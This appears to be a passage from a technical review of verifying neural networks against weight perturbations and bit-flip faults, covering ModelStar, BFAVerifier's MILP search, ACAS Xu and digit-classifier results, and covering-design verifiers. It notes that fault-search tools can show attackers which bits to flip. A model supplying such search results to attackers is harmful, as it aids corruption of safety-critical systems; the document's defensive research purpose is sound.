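| 4 | 0.2 | 69 | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 100 | 99 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 92 | 41 | 12 |
| 6 (output) | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 (output) | 1.0 | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The three methods agree in the output layer because no ReLU follows it, so all three bounds are exact. The 17 images not proved robust at 1% therefore have real violations. In layer 5, one ReLU layer separates the changed weights from the output, and ModelStar already proves more than twice as many images robust as Certificated-Robust at 0.2%. In layer 4, Formal-Robust's product includes one more row sum, and the method proves no images robust.

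Zubair and colleagues summarise the gain as up to 60% more images verified, but the difference in the first layer is larger, at 68.5% of the test images. The advantage depends heavily on the size of the change. For a 0.1% change in layers 4 and 5, ModelStar verifies only one more image.

The gap between ModelStar and Certificated-Robust is wider when two layers change at once. With changes of some sizes in layers 3 and 4, ModelStar verified all 200 images and Certificated-Robust verified none. But the changes in this test were only 0.001% to 0.03% of layer 3's range, while the tests of layer 3 alone used 0.05% to 0.2%. Zubair and colleagues left out Formal-Robust because they said the paper gave no bound for changes to several layers, but its Theorems 2 and 3 do.

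The experiments on VGG19, a large image classifier, changed weights only in the three fully connected layers because the convolutional layers needed too much time and memory. The first of the three has about 103 million weights. With changes of 0.01%, ModelStar proved 15 of 20 images safe and Certificated-Robust proved 8, but ModelStar took up to about twice as long. With changes of 1%, ModelStar took an average of 120 minutes per image on a machine with 64 processor cores and 512 GB of memory.

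The other two networks come from aviation. One advises on avoiding collisions, and the other predicts how long a component will last. Their safety properties cover ranges of inputs, but the experiments used only the midpoint of each range. The proofs therefore show that a property still holds at the midpoint when the weights change, but they don't cover the rest of the range.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes how ModelStar became part of NNV, a general verification toolbox. It now accepts uncertain inputs and uncertain weights together, but it does not support attention layers, so it cannot verify language models. It also assumes the network computes with real numbers, so it does not model the rounding in integer arithmetic.

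Quantising weights to 9 bits moves each one by up to about 0.1% of the range, so the table shows that rounding either layer 4 or layer 5 alone to 9 bits doesn't change the classification of any of the 100 images. However, quantisation normally rounds every layer of a network, and these proofs allow only one layer to change.

### Do these certificates cover bit flips?

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, found that bit errors in quantised weights are much more severe than rounding errors and produce a different pattern of noise. In the quantisation scheme that Zhang and colleagues use, the range of an 8-bit layer is at most 254 steps. Flipping the sign bit moves a weight by 128 steps, which is at least 50.4% of the range and slightly more than the largest weight. Even flipping the lowest bit moves a weight by at least 0.39% of the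 range.

The certificates for layer 4 at 0.1% therefore allow each weight to move by about a quarter of a step, which is less than any bit flip would move it. The certificates for the output layer at 0.5% cover a flip of the lowest bit if the layer uses the full range. The largest change in any of the ModelStar experiments was 24% of the range, in the output layer of the small convolutional network. This is less than half the change that a sign flip causes.

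Better verifiers could not close this gap. If every weight in a layer can move by 128 steps, one permitted change sets them all to zero. The layer then passes on only its biases, so the network gives the same answer for every image unless some connections bypass the layer. A certificate covering changes this large can therefore hold only for images of one class, which is at most 20 of the 200 test images, since the set has 20 of each digit. Training with smaller weights does not help, because a sign flip always changes a weight by slightly more than the layer's largest weight.

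A small certificate can still cover a single large fault indirectly. In a fully connected layer, the certificate shows that the answer is correct whenever each neuron's sum moves by at most ε‖z‖₁. A fault that changes one weight by δ moves one sum by δ|z_i|, where z_i is the value that this weight multiplies. The certificate therefore covers the fault if

δ|z_i| ≤ ε‖z‖₁.

In other words, z_i must make up at most ε/δ of the layer's total input. The next table gives this limit for a certificate at 0.1% in a layer that uses the full range.

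| Steps moved by the flip | Change (% of range) | Largest permitted share of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 25% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.3% |
| 16 | 6.3 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 25.2 | 0.40% |
| 128 (sign) | 50.4 | 0.20% |

Layer 4 of the digit classifier receives 256 values, so the largest makes up at least 1/256, or 0.39%, of their total. The layer's certificate at 0.1% therefore never covers every individual sign flip in its weights, but it covers most flips of low bits. The first fully connected layer of VGG19 receives 25,088 values. A certificate at 0.01% for this layer covers every individual sign flip if no value exceeds about 0.02% of the total, which is possible if activity is spread widely enough. Checking the values takes one run of the network. The same argument applies to faults in several neurons at once, as long as each neuron's sum stays within its limit.

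ModelStar can perturb selected weights instead of the whole layer. For the remaining flips, a verifier could therefore give one weight an interval wide enough to cover all its bit flips and keep the other weights fixed. The star set then has a single generator and is exact at that layer for a single input. This also holds in a convolution, whereas SymPoly treats the copies of a shared weight as if they could differ.

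Checking weights one at a time requires one run per weight, which is 2,560 runs per image for the output layer of the digit classifier and 802,816 for its first layer. A run that gives several weights wide intervals would cover every combination of faults among them, but the bounds would be looser. VeriVITAL recommends choosing subsets of weights in large layers to save time, and the tool has a function for this, but Zubair and colleagues published results only for changes to whole layers.

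Perturbing chosen subsets of weights would be most useful for analog chips with both drift and stuck devices, because a single star set can give one weight in a layer a wide interval for a stuck device and the rest narrow intervals for drift. Neither a uniform bound on the layer nor a list of bit flips can describe that combination.

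## Exact search for a breaking fault, and what it found

BFAVerifier's second stage resolves the parameters for which SymPoly returned "unknown". If there are none, the network is tolerant. Otherwise the tool builds one MILP for all of them, and a solver searches for a parameter, a flipped value and an input that together violate the property. Any solution is a breaking fault, and if none exists, the network is tolerant.

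### One binary variable per flipped value

Suppose a suspect parameter has the stored value w, and the permitted flips can turn it into any of the values w¹, …, w^R. For an 8-bit parameter, R is 8 with one flip and 162 with up to four. Zhang and colleagues give each of these values its own variable δ, which is either 0 or 1, and write the corrupted parameter as

w̃ = w + (w¹ − w)δ₁ + (w² − w)δ₂ + … + (w^R − w)δ_R.

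If all of a parameter's δ variables are 0, it keeps its stored value, and if δ_j is 1, it becomes w^j. Another constraint requires the δ variables of all suspect parameters to add up to 1, so the solver must choose exactly one parameter and one new value for it. This excludes the intact network, which k-fault tolerance includes, so in general the sum should be at most 1. The exclusion did not matter in the experiments, because Zhang and colleagues only used input regions where the intact network was already known to be correct.

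The small network from the earlier sections shows how this works. Let both inputs range from 0.8 to 1.2, so that the second hidden neuron h lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the first output is 0. Suppose two parameters are suspect: the second output's weight on h, stored as −1, and the second output's bias, stored as 0. With one flip allowed, their corrupted values in steps of 1/7 are

w̃ = −1 − δ₁ − 2δ₂ − 4δ₃ + 8δ₄

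b̃ = δ₅ + 2δ₆ + 4δ₇ − 8δ₈,

and the eight δ variables add up to 1. The network's answer changes to class 2 if w̃h + b̃ is above 0.

One solution is δ₄ = 1, the sign flip that turns the weight into 7. Another is δ₅ = 1 with h = 0.8, the bias flip that only causes a tie at the input (1, 1). The solver can find this fault because it searches over inputs and faults together.

With more than two classes, each rival class gets a 0-or-1 variable that records whether it beats the correct class, and at least one of these variables must be 1. The printed constraints mistakenly exclude every case in which a higher-numbered rival ties with the correct class, so they would miss a fault that produces such a tie while a third class wins. An implementation should allow the tie and count it as a loss for the rival.

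### Keeping the products linear

The expression w̃h contains products such as δ₄h, and both factors are unknown. Zhang and colleagues do not write out how to handle them, but the standard method is short. Let p stand for δh, where h lies between 0 and a known upper bound u. The constraints are

0 ≤ p ≤ uδ and h − u(1 − δ) ≤ p ≤ h.

If δ is 0, the first pair forces p to be 0. If δ is 1, the second pair forces p to equal h. The other constraints hold automatically in each case, so together the constraints are equivalent to p = δh. For a network input x between l and u, where l may be negative, the constraints become lδ ≤ p ≤ uδ and x − u(1 − δ) ≤ p ≤ x − l(1 − δ). A bias needs no such product.

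This works only because δ has two possible values. If the weight could take any value in an interval, four linear constraints would bound the product but not determine its exact value.

The encoding also handles shared parameters exactly. In a convolution, the same δ variables appear at every position that uses a given weight, so all copies of the weight change together. SymPoly's bounds lose this constraint. The encoding needs one product for each pair of position and flipped value. For a 3 × 3 grid on a 28 × 28 image, a single 8-bit weight has 676 positions and 8 flipped values, which requires 5,408 products.

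The neurons after the fault use the standard exact ReLU encoding, with bounds that must hold for every candidate fault. These bounds are wider than the intact network's, so more neurons need a 0-or-1 variable.

Using one variable per flipped value requires many binary variables when several bits may flip. In one group of experiments on 8-bit networks with up to four flips, SymPoly left about 0.6% of roughly 120,000 parameters unproved. These 700 or so parameters, with 162 values each, require more than 110,000 binary variables. One variable per bit would be enough, since flipping a given bit always adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Each parameter would then need eight variables, of which at most four may be 1, and a ninth to mark the parameter as the faulty one. This would cut the total to about 6,500, although a smaller MILP is not always faster to solve.

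Since the MILP needs only a list of values, it also works for networks that mix integers of different lengths. Floating-point parameters are harder because, although a 32-bit float has only 32 single-flip values, some can be around 10³⁷, and constants that large make a solver's arithmetic unreliable. Zhang and colleagues leave this case to future work. They argue that attacks and tests are more useful for floating-point networks anyway, because nearly all such networks can be broken.

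### Why the combination is sound and complete

Every parameter that SymPoly removes is safe, because SymPoly is sound. For the parameters that remain, the MILP has a solution exactly when one of them has a breaking flip. BFAVerifier is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks with one faulty parameter. SymPoly runs in polynomial time, but the MILP search can take exponential time.

Linear constraints can only enclose the sigmoid and tanh curves between straight pieces. If the resulting MILP has no solution, the network is still tolerant, but a solution may use a neuron value that the curve never takes. The method is then sound but not complete, so Zhang and colleagues ran only SymPoly on these networks. They could have checked each solution by running the network with the suggested fault and input to see whether the fault actually breaks it.

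Software can make errors even when the mathematical method it implements is complete and sound. Gurobi, the solver that BFAVerifier uses, treats a constraint as satisfied if it holds to within a small numerical tolerance. Anyone can check a reported breaking fault by running the network once, but a wrong proof is much harder to notice. *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies image classifiers when only a few pixels change, describes wrong results from another tool, the bound-propagation library auto_LiRPA. The library reported some cases as verified although other tools had found inputs that broke them, because it assumed that every input lies between 0 and 1, which was not true of these networks.

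An attacker can also use a breaking fault, since it specifies the parameter, the bits to flip and an input. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use BFAVerifier to find bits worth flipping.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks score five possible instructions: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. DeepPoly could prove few of the standard safety properties for the original networks even without faults, so Zhang and colleagues used 45 retrained ones. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 8-bit parameters, and their average accuracy is 86.6%. Without faults, 55 network-property pairs were provable. Zhang and colleagues tested each pair with up to 1, 2 and 4 bit flips in any one parameter, giving 165 tasks with a one-hour limit each.

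| Situation and required instruction | Tasks | Proved | Breaking fault found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: weak left | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: weak right | 27 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: strong left | 24 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: strong right | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Intruder near, coming from the left: strong right | 21 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
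| Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 42 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| Total | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

All but one of the proofs concern the distant intruder. When the intruder was ahead or near, the search found a breaking fault in 120 of 123 tasks.

A single flip that breaks a network also counts as a fault of "up to two" or "up to four" flips, which makes it possible to work out how often one flip is enough. Every task for "weak left" and for the first "strong right" property has a breaking fault, so one flip breaks all 17 of those pairs. The single proof for "weak right" must belong to a single-flip task, so one flip breaks the other 8 of its 9 pairs. A second run, without SymPoly's halving of intervals, also broke the "strong left" task that had timed out, so one flip breaks all 8 of those pairs. For the intruder from the left, one flip breaks at least 6 of 7 pairs. Altogether, one flipped bit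 can cause a wrong instruction in at least 39 of the 41 pairs with a nearby intruder.

Each property covers a range of positions and speeds, and a fault counts if it makes the network give a wrong instruction at even one point in that range. The results therefore show that these networks cannot be proved fault-tolerant, but not how likely a flip would be to cause a collision.

SymPoly proved between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters safe, depending on the property, in about six minutes per task. In a network with about 13,000 parameters, even 0.1% leaves about 13 parameters still unproven. The MILP search then took an average of 4 seconds for the easiest property and nearly 4 minutes for the hardest. Without halving, SymPoly left the solver more work, and timeouts rose from 18 to 25.

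### Small digit classifiers

Zhang and colleagues also tested twelve small classifiers of handwritten digits (six architectures, each in 4-bit and 8-bit versions). They used the same number of images, input regions and flip limits as in their comparison of SymPoly with the direct method. BFAVerifier settled all 2,160 tasks within the time limit. Zhang and colleagues describe this as verifying "the absence of BFAs" for all of them, but in many of the tasks BFAVerifier found a breaking fault. The next table gives the results for the 8-bit networks with one flip and a fixed image.

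| Hidden layers | Parameters | Accuracy | Images proved safe | Images with a breaking fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 neurons | 8,280 | 92.83% | 0 | 20 |
| 3 of 30 neurons | 26,620 | 96.38% | 11 | 9 |
| 3 of 50 neurons | 47,360 | 96.38% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 neurons | 8,500 | 92.87% | 0 | 20 |
| 5 of 30 neurons | 28,480 | 96.95% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 of 50 neurons | 52,460 | 97.20% | 0 | 20 |

Of the 120 images, 51 were safe and 69 were not, although SymPoly proved over 99% of the parameters safe in every network. SymPoly alone settled 47 of the 51 safe cases.

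Five of the six networks gave the same result for all 20 images, which suggests that a few flips cause most of the errors. If one flip raises the output for "3" above all the others on nearly every image, and another does the same for "8", then at least one of them will cause almost any image to be misclassified. The 20 results from one network are therefore far from independent.

A verifier is hardly necessary for fixed images. The largest of these networks has 52,460 parameters and so 419,680 possible single-bit flips. Running the network once for each flip takes about 22 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in a few seconds, whereas BFAVerifier needed almost six minutes per image. Testing every flip is also exact when there is only one input. BFAVerifier is useful for regions that contain too many inputs to test.

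### Wider networks and larger regions

The next experiments used two ReLU networks, one with three hidden layers and one with five, each layer with 100 neurons, again in 4-bit and 8-bit versions. Each row of the table covers 120 tasks, which combine both networks, 20 images per network and limits of 1, 2 and 4 flips.

| Bits | Radius | Proved | Breaking fault found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
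| 4 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 118 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 76 | 5 | 39 |
| 8 | 0 | 119 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 114 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 65 | 6 | 49 |

The three-layer network had 316 proofs, 10 breaking faults and 34 timeouts, and the five-layer network had 296, 10 and 54. The paper's summary lists 360 solved tasks for the three-layer network, but this includes the timeouts, and the correct number is 326. SymPoly alone supplied 592 of the 612 proofs. The MILP search ran on the 128 tasks that SymPoly could not prove. It proved 20 of them, found a breaking fault in 20 and ran out of time on 88.

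All the timeouts are at radius 4. When Zhang and colleagues raised the time limit to four hours, the solver found some more breaking faults, but mostly more proofs of safety. Most of the unsolved tasks may therefore be safe.

In the 4-bit networks at radius 4, the search found three breaking faults when it allowed up to two flips, but only two when it allowed up to four. Every fault of up to two flips is also allowed under the higher limit, so at least one of the cases that timed out there must have a breaking fault that the tool had already found. Reusing earlier answers would have avoided this. A breaking fault remains valid when the region grows or more flips are allowed, and a proof remains valid when the region shrinks or fewer flips are allowed. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) studies a related idea for ordinary verification, where a MILP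 solver starts from information gained on an earlier problem.

Verification could not finish within the one-hour limit for networks with 512 or 1,024 neurons per layer. One task for a network with three layers of 512 neurons took about 14 hours, with 8-bit parameters, radius 2 and one flip. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible attacks and the size of the MILP, but SymPoly alone would exceed the limit. In the same setting, it took about 2,030 seconds to complete about 240,000 runs on the 100-neuron networks, or 8.5 milliseconds per run. The wider network has 1.2 million parameters and needs about 2.4 million runs, which would take more than five hours even if each run were no slower. Because the runs are independent, more graphics processors would shorten this part, but not the MILP search.

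Zhang and colleagues also replaced the ReLU in the three-layer, 100-neuron network with a sigmoid or tanh. SymPoly proved 347 of 360 tasks with sigmoid, 311 with tanh and 302 with ReLU. This may be because a sigmoid neuron never outputs more than 1, however large its sum, which could limit the damage a flip can do. They tested only one architecture, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

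### Where the vulnerable parameters are

In the ACAS Xu networks, the early layers had a higher proportion of parameters that SymPoly could not prove safe. In the small digit classifiers, this proportion was highest in the middle layers. Biases were also much less vulnerable in these classifiers than in ACAS Xu. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early layers matter most in ACAS Xu because they extract the features that the rest of the network depends on, and that the middle layers of the digit classifiers have little redundancy to absorb errors.

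The ACAS Xu pattern may partly come from the method. The counts include every parameter that SymPoly could not prove safe, whether or not it has a real breaking flip. A fault in an early layer passes through more ReLUs before it reaches the output, and over a large input region the bounds loosen at each one. SymPoly would therefore fail to prove more early parameters safe even if every layer were equally vulnerable. The counts for the digit classifiers do not have this problem, because they come from fixed images, where nearly every unproved parameter has a real breaking flip.

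Most of each digit image is black, which may also explain why the first layer is safe. Black pixels have the value zero, so a flip in a weight that multiplies one cannot affect the result for that image. In the smallest network, the first layer holds about 95% of all parameters. The high share of safe parameters in these networks is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network, and which weights matter depends on the image. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, and these are rarely all zero.

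Larger networks also seem to concentrate the damage in a small share of their weights. *SANAI* estimated the damage that an attack on each weight of a ResNet-18 image classifier would do, and found it concentrated in the top 1% of weights. The layers that hold these weights make up about a quarter of the model. The scores estimate lost accuracy, so flipping a bit in a weight outside the top 1% could still make the network misclassify a particular image.

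### Network size and bit width

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger networks are more robust against bit flips. With fixed images, 8-bit quantisation and one flip, all 40 tasks on the 100-neuron networks ended in a proof, compared with 51 of 120 on the smaller networks. But among the small networks, the largest and most accurate failed on every image, while one with about half as many parameters passed on every image. Training each architecture several times would show whether size or chance differences between individual networks explain these results. The training method may also have differed. The paper's table captions say that the small networks were trained with quantisation in mind and the larger ones were quantised after training, but the main text says that all of them were quantised after training.

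The evidence that fewer bits make a network more robust is even weaker. In the 100-neuron networks, the search found 7 breaking faults with 4-bit parameters and 13 with 8-bit parameters. Because the tasks overlap, each total could come from just three images. The results for individual parameters suggest the opposite. With fixed images and one flip, SymPoly left 1.45% of the sampled parameters unproved in the 4-bit networks and 0.97% in the 8-bit ones. There is no obvious reason for 4 bits to be safer in the worst case, since a sign flip moves a 4-bit parameter slightly further (8/7 of the layer's largest parameter) than an 8-bit one (128/127).

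Testing twenty images per network can prove that breaking faults exist, since one example is enough, but not that they are rare. Even if all 20 randomly chosen images are safe, up to 14% of all images could have a breaking fault, at 95% confidence. The selection also favoured easy images, because Zhang and colleagues used only those that the intact network classifies correctly throughout the largest region. This excluded images close to the boundary between two classes, where a small fault does the most harm.

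### Alternatives to a general-purpose solver

Results for changed inputs suggest that a specialised search might reduce the timeouts seen with a general MILP solver. *FocusBranch* deals with attacks that may alter only a few pixels, so it also has to search through many possible choices. It uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards those that bounds can settle. On fully connected networks, it verified more cases than a pure MILP and was faster on average. The MILP verified no convolutional cases with 3 to 6 changed pixels, while *FocusBranch* remained effective. The gain may not carry over in full to corrupted weights, because a changed pixel only shifts the sums in the first layer, whereas a flipped weight can sit in any layer and multiplies a value that varies with the input.

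Other 2026 verifiers that allow weights to vary, such as ModelStar, address continuous changes. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) models how manufacturing differences alter each neuron of an analog chip and computes the possible outputs. A polynomial zonotope is a set whose points are polynomials in bounded unknowns, so it can directly represent the product of an uncertain weight and an uncertain activation. The method handled fully connected and convolutional networks, including digit classifiers. Such bounds could replace SymPoly's where a fault passes through many layers, but deciding whether a particular bit flip breaks the network would still require an exact search.

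## From one corrupted weight to k

BFAVerifier's proofs each cover a single faulty parameter, and even together they do not cover two faulty parameters at once. In the small 4-bit network, for example, the first hidden neuron adds the weights −7 and −3 on the input (1, 1) and gets −10 steps, which the ReLU turns into 0. Flipping the sign bit of the first weight changes it to 1, and flipping the sign bit of the second changes it to 5. Either flip alone raises the sum to −2, so the neuron still outputs 0 and the network's outputs stay the same. Both flips together raise the sum to 6 steps, or 0.6. The first output then falls from 0 to −0.6, the second rises from −0.143 to 0.371, and the prediction becomes "class 2".

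### How faults combine

On this input, 43 of the network's 48 single flips leave the answer unchanged. These 43 flips form 845 pairs that affect two different parameters, and 12 of the pairs change the answer. Four of them switch on the first hidden neuron, as above. The other eight contain the flip that raises the second output's bias to one step, which on its own causes only a tie. The partner flip lowers the value of the second hidden neuron, which had been reducing the second output, and this breaks the tie in favour of class 2.

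The effects of faults in different layers can also multiply. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two neurons in a row, each with a weight of 1, so the output is 1. A fault that changes either weight to 3 raises the output by 2. If both weights change to 3, the output is 9, an increase of 8.

Because of these interactions, BFAVerifier cannot combine its two stages in the same way for multiple faults. For one fault, the tool can discard every parameter that SymPoly proves safe and pass only the rest to the exact search. With a second fault, the same filter would discard the weights −7 and −3 and miss the pair that breaks the network.

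Weights on black pixels can be excluded from the search for any k, because they multiply an input of zero and faults do not change the input. The smallest digit classifier in Zhang and colleagues' experiments has 8,280 parameters, including ten weights for each pixel. If 600 of an image's 784 pixels are black, this excludes 6,000 parameters. Weights that multiply the output of a switched-off hidden neuron cannot be excluded when k is greater than one, because another fault may switch the neuron on.

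### The number of combinations

Suppose k of a network's P parameters are faulty, each parameter has Q bits, and up to n bits flip in each faulty one. Zhang and colleagues count

C(P, k) × (C(Q, 1) + … + C(Q, n))^k

possible faults, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For the classifier with 8,280 parameters of 8 bits, this gives:

| Faulty parameters | Sets of parameters | Faults with one flip in each | Faults with up to four flips in each |
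|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,280 | 66,240 | 1.3 million |
| 2 | 34 million | 2.2 billion | 900 billion |
| 3 | 95 billion | 48 trillion | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

SymPoly can treat several parameters as symbols at once, so one run can cover many flip patterns, but each set of parameters would still need its own runs. For one fault, BFAVerifier took about 30 seconds per image on this network, with two runs per parameter. At the same speed, checking all pairs would take about 70 hours per image (four runs per pair), and checking all triples would take about 44 years (eight runs per triple). Dropping the weights of 600 black pixels would cut the time for pairs to about 5 hours.

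Zhang and colleagues limited their work to one faulty parameter, partly because common Rowhammer tools typically flip only one bit and partly because checking every pair of parameters would be too slow. Their tool's main loop would need only a small change to handle pairs, but there are too many pairs to run. They consider it difficult to sort the pairs into groups that a single run can cover, and leave that problem to future work.

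Their first reason has since weakened. In the attack on a real machine described earlier, Abumandour and colleagues flipped an average of about ten bits of a ResNet50. Chance errors can also corrupt several weights at once. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) simulates a particle strike as a run of up to 256 neighbouring bits that all flip. The run lengths follow a distribution matched to published measurements, with a mean of 2.65 bits and a median of 1, and 33% of strikes flip more than one bit. If a strike can begin at any bit, this distribution implies that about 12% of strikes corrupt two or more 8-bit weights.

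The simulation assumes that the weights entering one neuron sit next to each other in memory, so a burst would mostly hit weights of the same neuron, like the two sign flips in the small network. The layout also keeps the number of cases manageable. The 66,240 possible starting bits and 256 lengths give fewer than 17 million bursts, compared with 2.2 billion pairs of single flips. For a single image, a computer could test every burst by running the network. But an attacker may be able to flip bits that are far apart.

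### A search with a budget of k

The exact search needs only a small change to allow k faults. BFAVerifier's MILP has a 0-or-1 variable for each flipped value and requires all these variables to add up to 1. For k faults, the variables of each parameter must add up to at most 1, and all of them together to at most k. In the small network, let a and b mark the two sign flips in the first hidden neuron. Its sum in steps is then

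z = −10 + 8a + 8b.

If one fault is allowed, z is at most −2, but if two are allowed, z can reach 6, and the solver finds the faults that break the property.

This encoding stays exact when the corrupted weights are in different layers. A corrupted weight in a later layer multiplies a value that already depends on earlier faults, but each product is still between a 0-or-1 variable and a bounded number, which linear constraints can express.

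The number of variables does not depend on k. With one flip allowed per parameter, the classifier with 8,280 parameters needs 66,240 variables, even for k = 3, where three parameters can be corrupted in 48 trillion ways. With up to four flips allowed per parameter, it would need 1.3 million variables if each possible corrupted value had its own. Using one variable per bit, plus one per parameter to mark whether it is corrupted, reduces this to 74,520. Variables for individual bits also make it possible to limit the total number of flips across all parameters, which suits an attacker for whom every flip takes time.

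With k faults, the difficulty is the time needed to solve the MILP. It must include every parameter that can affect the output, because the filter for single faults no longer applies. The bounds on each neuron must also hold for any k faults, so they are wider and leave more ReLUs undecided. In the experiments on 100-neuron networks, SymPoly typically left a few hundred suspect parameters or fewer, and the solver still timed out on most of the tasks it received. For two faults, the MILP would have to include more than 100,000 parameters. Zhang and colleagues ran their MILP only with a single fault.

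A smaller search could still be useful to an attacker or a tester. If the solver may change only a few hundred chosen parameters, any pair it finds that breaks the network is a real one. If it finds none, this proves only that no pair among those parameters does.

### Adding up the largest effects

In the output layer, no search is needed for a single image. The effects of separate faults on the correct output's lead add up, so the largest reduction k faults can cause is exactly the sum of the k largest single-fault reductions.

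In the earlier example with a step size of 0.01 and hidden values of 1, a sign flip reduces the lead by at most 1.28. A lead of 4 therefore withstands any three faults in the output layer, which reduce it by at most 3.84, but four could reduce it by 5.12.

In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) proved the same rule for any linear function of an input in which at most t pixels may change, and compared it with two simpler bounds. Suppose five pixels can lower the function by 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and two of them may change. The function can then fall by at most 6 + 3 = 9. The first bound uses a box in which all five may change, which gives 13. The second uses a relaxation that limits only the total change, with each pixel's change measured as a fraction of its maximum. The first pixel can then change by twice its maximum, which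 gives 2 × 6 = 12. For images with many pixels, the relaxed set has almost the same volume as the smallest convex set containing all permitted changes, so volume is a poor guide to how tight a bound is.

The theorem concerns linear functions of numbers in intervals, so it holds for weights as well as pixels. Suppose all k faults are in one layer and the input is a single image. The values entering that layer are then known, so each neuron's sum is linear in the layer's weights, and bound propagation through the later layers gives a lower bound on the lead that is also linear in those weights. Subtracting the k largest effects from the bound's value for the intact weights gives a sound result. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the rule only on images.

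Adding up how much each fault alone changes the final output is unsound. Neither of the two sign flips in the small network has an effect on its own, but together they change the class. A verifier has to add the effects at the neuron's sum, before the ReLU. For the chain of two weights, adding the individual effects predicts an increase of at most 4, but the true increase is 8.

A sound version for several layers can use interval arithmetic. For each neuron and each j from 0 to k, the verifier computes an interval that covers the case where j faults may have occurred so far. It tries every way of dividing the j faults between the neuron's own parameters and the earlier layers. For each division, it takes the earlier neurons' intervals for their share of the faults, then uses them to calculate and add the largest effects of the neuron's own faults. The widest result is the neuron's interval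 for j faults. In the chain, one fault can raise the first neuron to 3, and a second can then raise the output to 3 × 3 = 9, which is correct.

The computation grows only with the square of k, but the bounds would be loose. Interval arithmetic already loses precision, and this method also allows all k faults to affect every neuron in a layer at the same time.

### Clearing many parameters at once

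Verifiers for changed pixels also face too many combinations to check one by one. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 16 billion sets of four pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. A verifier called Calzone checks larger groups of pixels instead. If it proves that a network classifies an image correctly whatever values a group of, say, 50 pixels takes, the proof also covers every set of four or five pixels within that group. Calzone therefore needs a collection of groups, called a covering design, in which every such set lies inside at least one group.

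The Fano plane is a small example. It has seven points, here called A to G, and seven groups of three:

ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG, CEF.

Every one of the 21 pairs of points lies in one of these groups, so seven proofs replace 21.

Calzone checks each group with fast bound propagation. If a proof fails, it replaces the group with smaller ones that cover the same sets of pixels. Once a group has only as many pixels as may change, Calzone decides the case with an exact MILP. Larger groups require fewer proofs, but those proofs fail more often. To choose the sizes, Calzone first tests 400 random groups of each size up to 99 pixels.

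*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) improved the choice of groups with a verifier called CoVerD. The best known covering designs exist only for certain numbers of points, which rarely match the size of an image. CoVerD takes a design with too many points and deletes the surplus ones from every group. If only points D to G of the Fano plane remain, its groups shrink to the six pairs of these points and one empty group. The groups may then differ in size, but they still cover every required combination of the remaining points. On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five.

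The same designs would work for parameters. A projective plane, the general form of the Fano plane, can have 9,507 points and 9,507 groups of 98. Deleting 1,227 points leaves 8,280, one for each parameter of the small digit classifier, in groups of about 85. If a verifier could prove every group safe, 9,507 proofs would cover all 34 million pairs of parameters. A similar design covers the 95 billion triples with about two million groups of about 68.

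Proving those groups safe is the hard part, because a proof for a group of 85 parameters covers 85 simultaneous faults, although the fault model allows only two. Many sign flips at once could change almost any neuron, so most groups of this size would probably fail and the verifier would have to split them. For pixels, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen reduced the problem by allowing only t changes within each group and adding up the t largest effects. This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

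*FocusBranch* goes further and divides the cases by where the changes occur. Each case specifies a set of pixels and the minimum number of changes inside it. In the example with effects of 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1, requiring at least one of the two changes to affect the third or fourth pixel lowers the limit from 9 to 2 + 6 = 8. If the set is a single pixel, one proof covers every combination that includes that pixel. Where the proof fails, *FocusBranch* requires a second pixel to change as well, and so on. It uses samples to estimate whether to start with such cases or with large groups.

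Both verifiers in the next table use the rule of the largest effects. The experiments covered 13 networks for three changed pixels and 11 networks for more than three. Each case had a 30-minute limit, except on the largest network.

| Changed pixels | Sets of pixels in a 28 × 28 image | Cases | Proved by *FocusBranch* | Proved by the improved CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 954 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
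| 4 | 16 billion | 849 | 98.8% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 740 | 86.6% | 50.7% |
| 6 | 320 trillion | 646 | 56.8% | 20.3% |

The cases leave out images for which an attack had already found a harmful change. The 11 networks classified 1,058 test images correctly. For six changed pixels, *FocusBranch* proved 367 of them safe, an attack had already found a harmful change for 412, and the other 279 remained unresolved.

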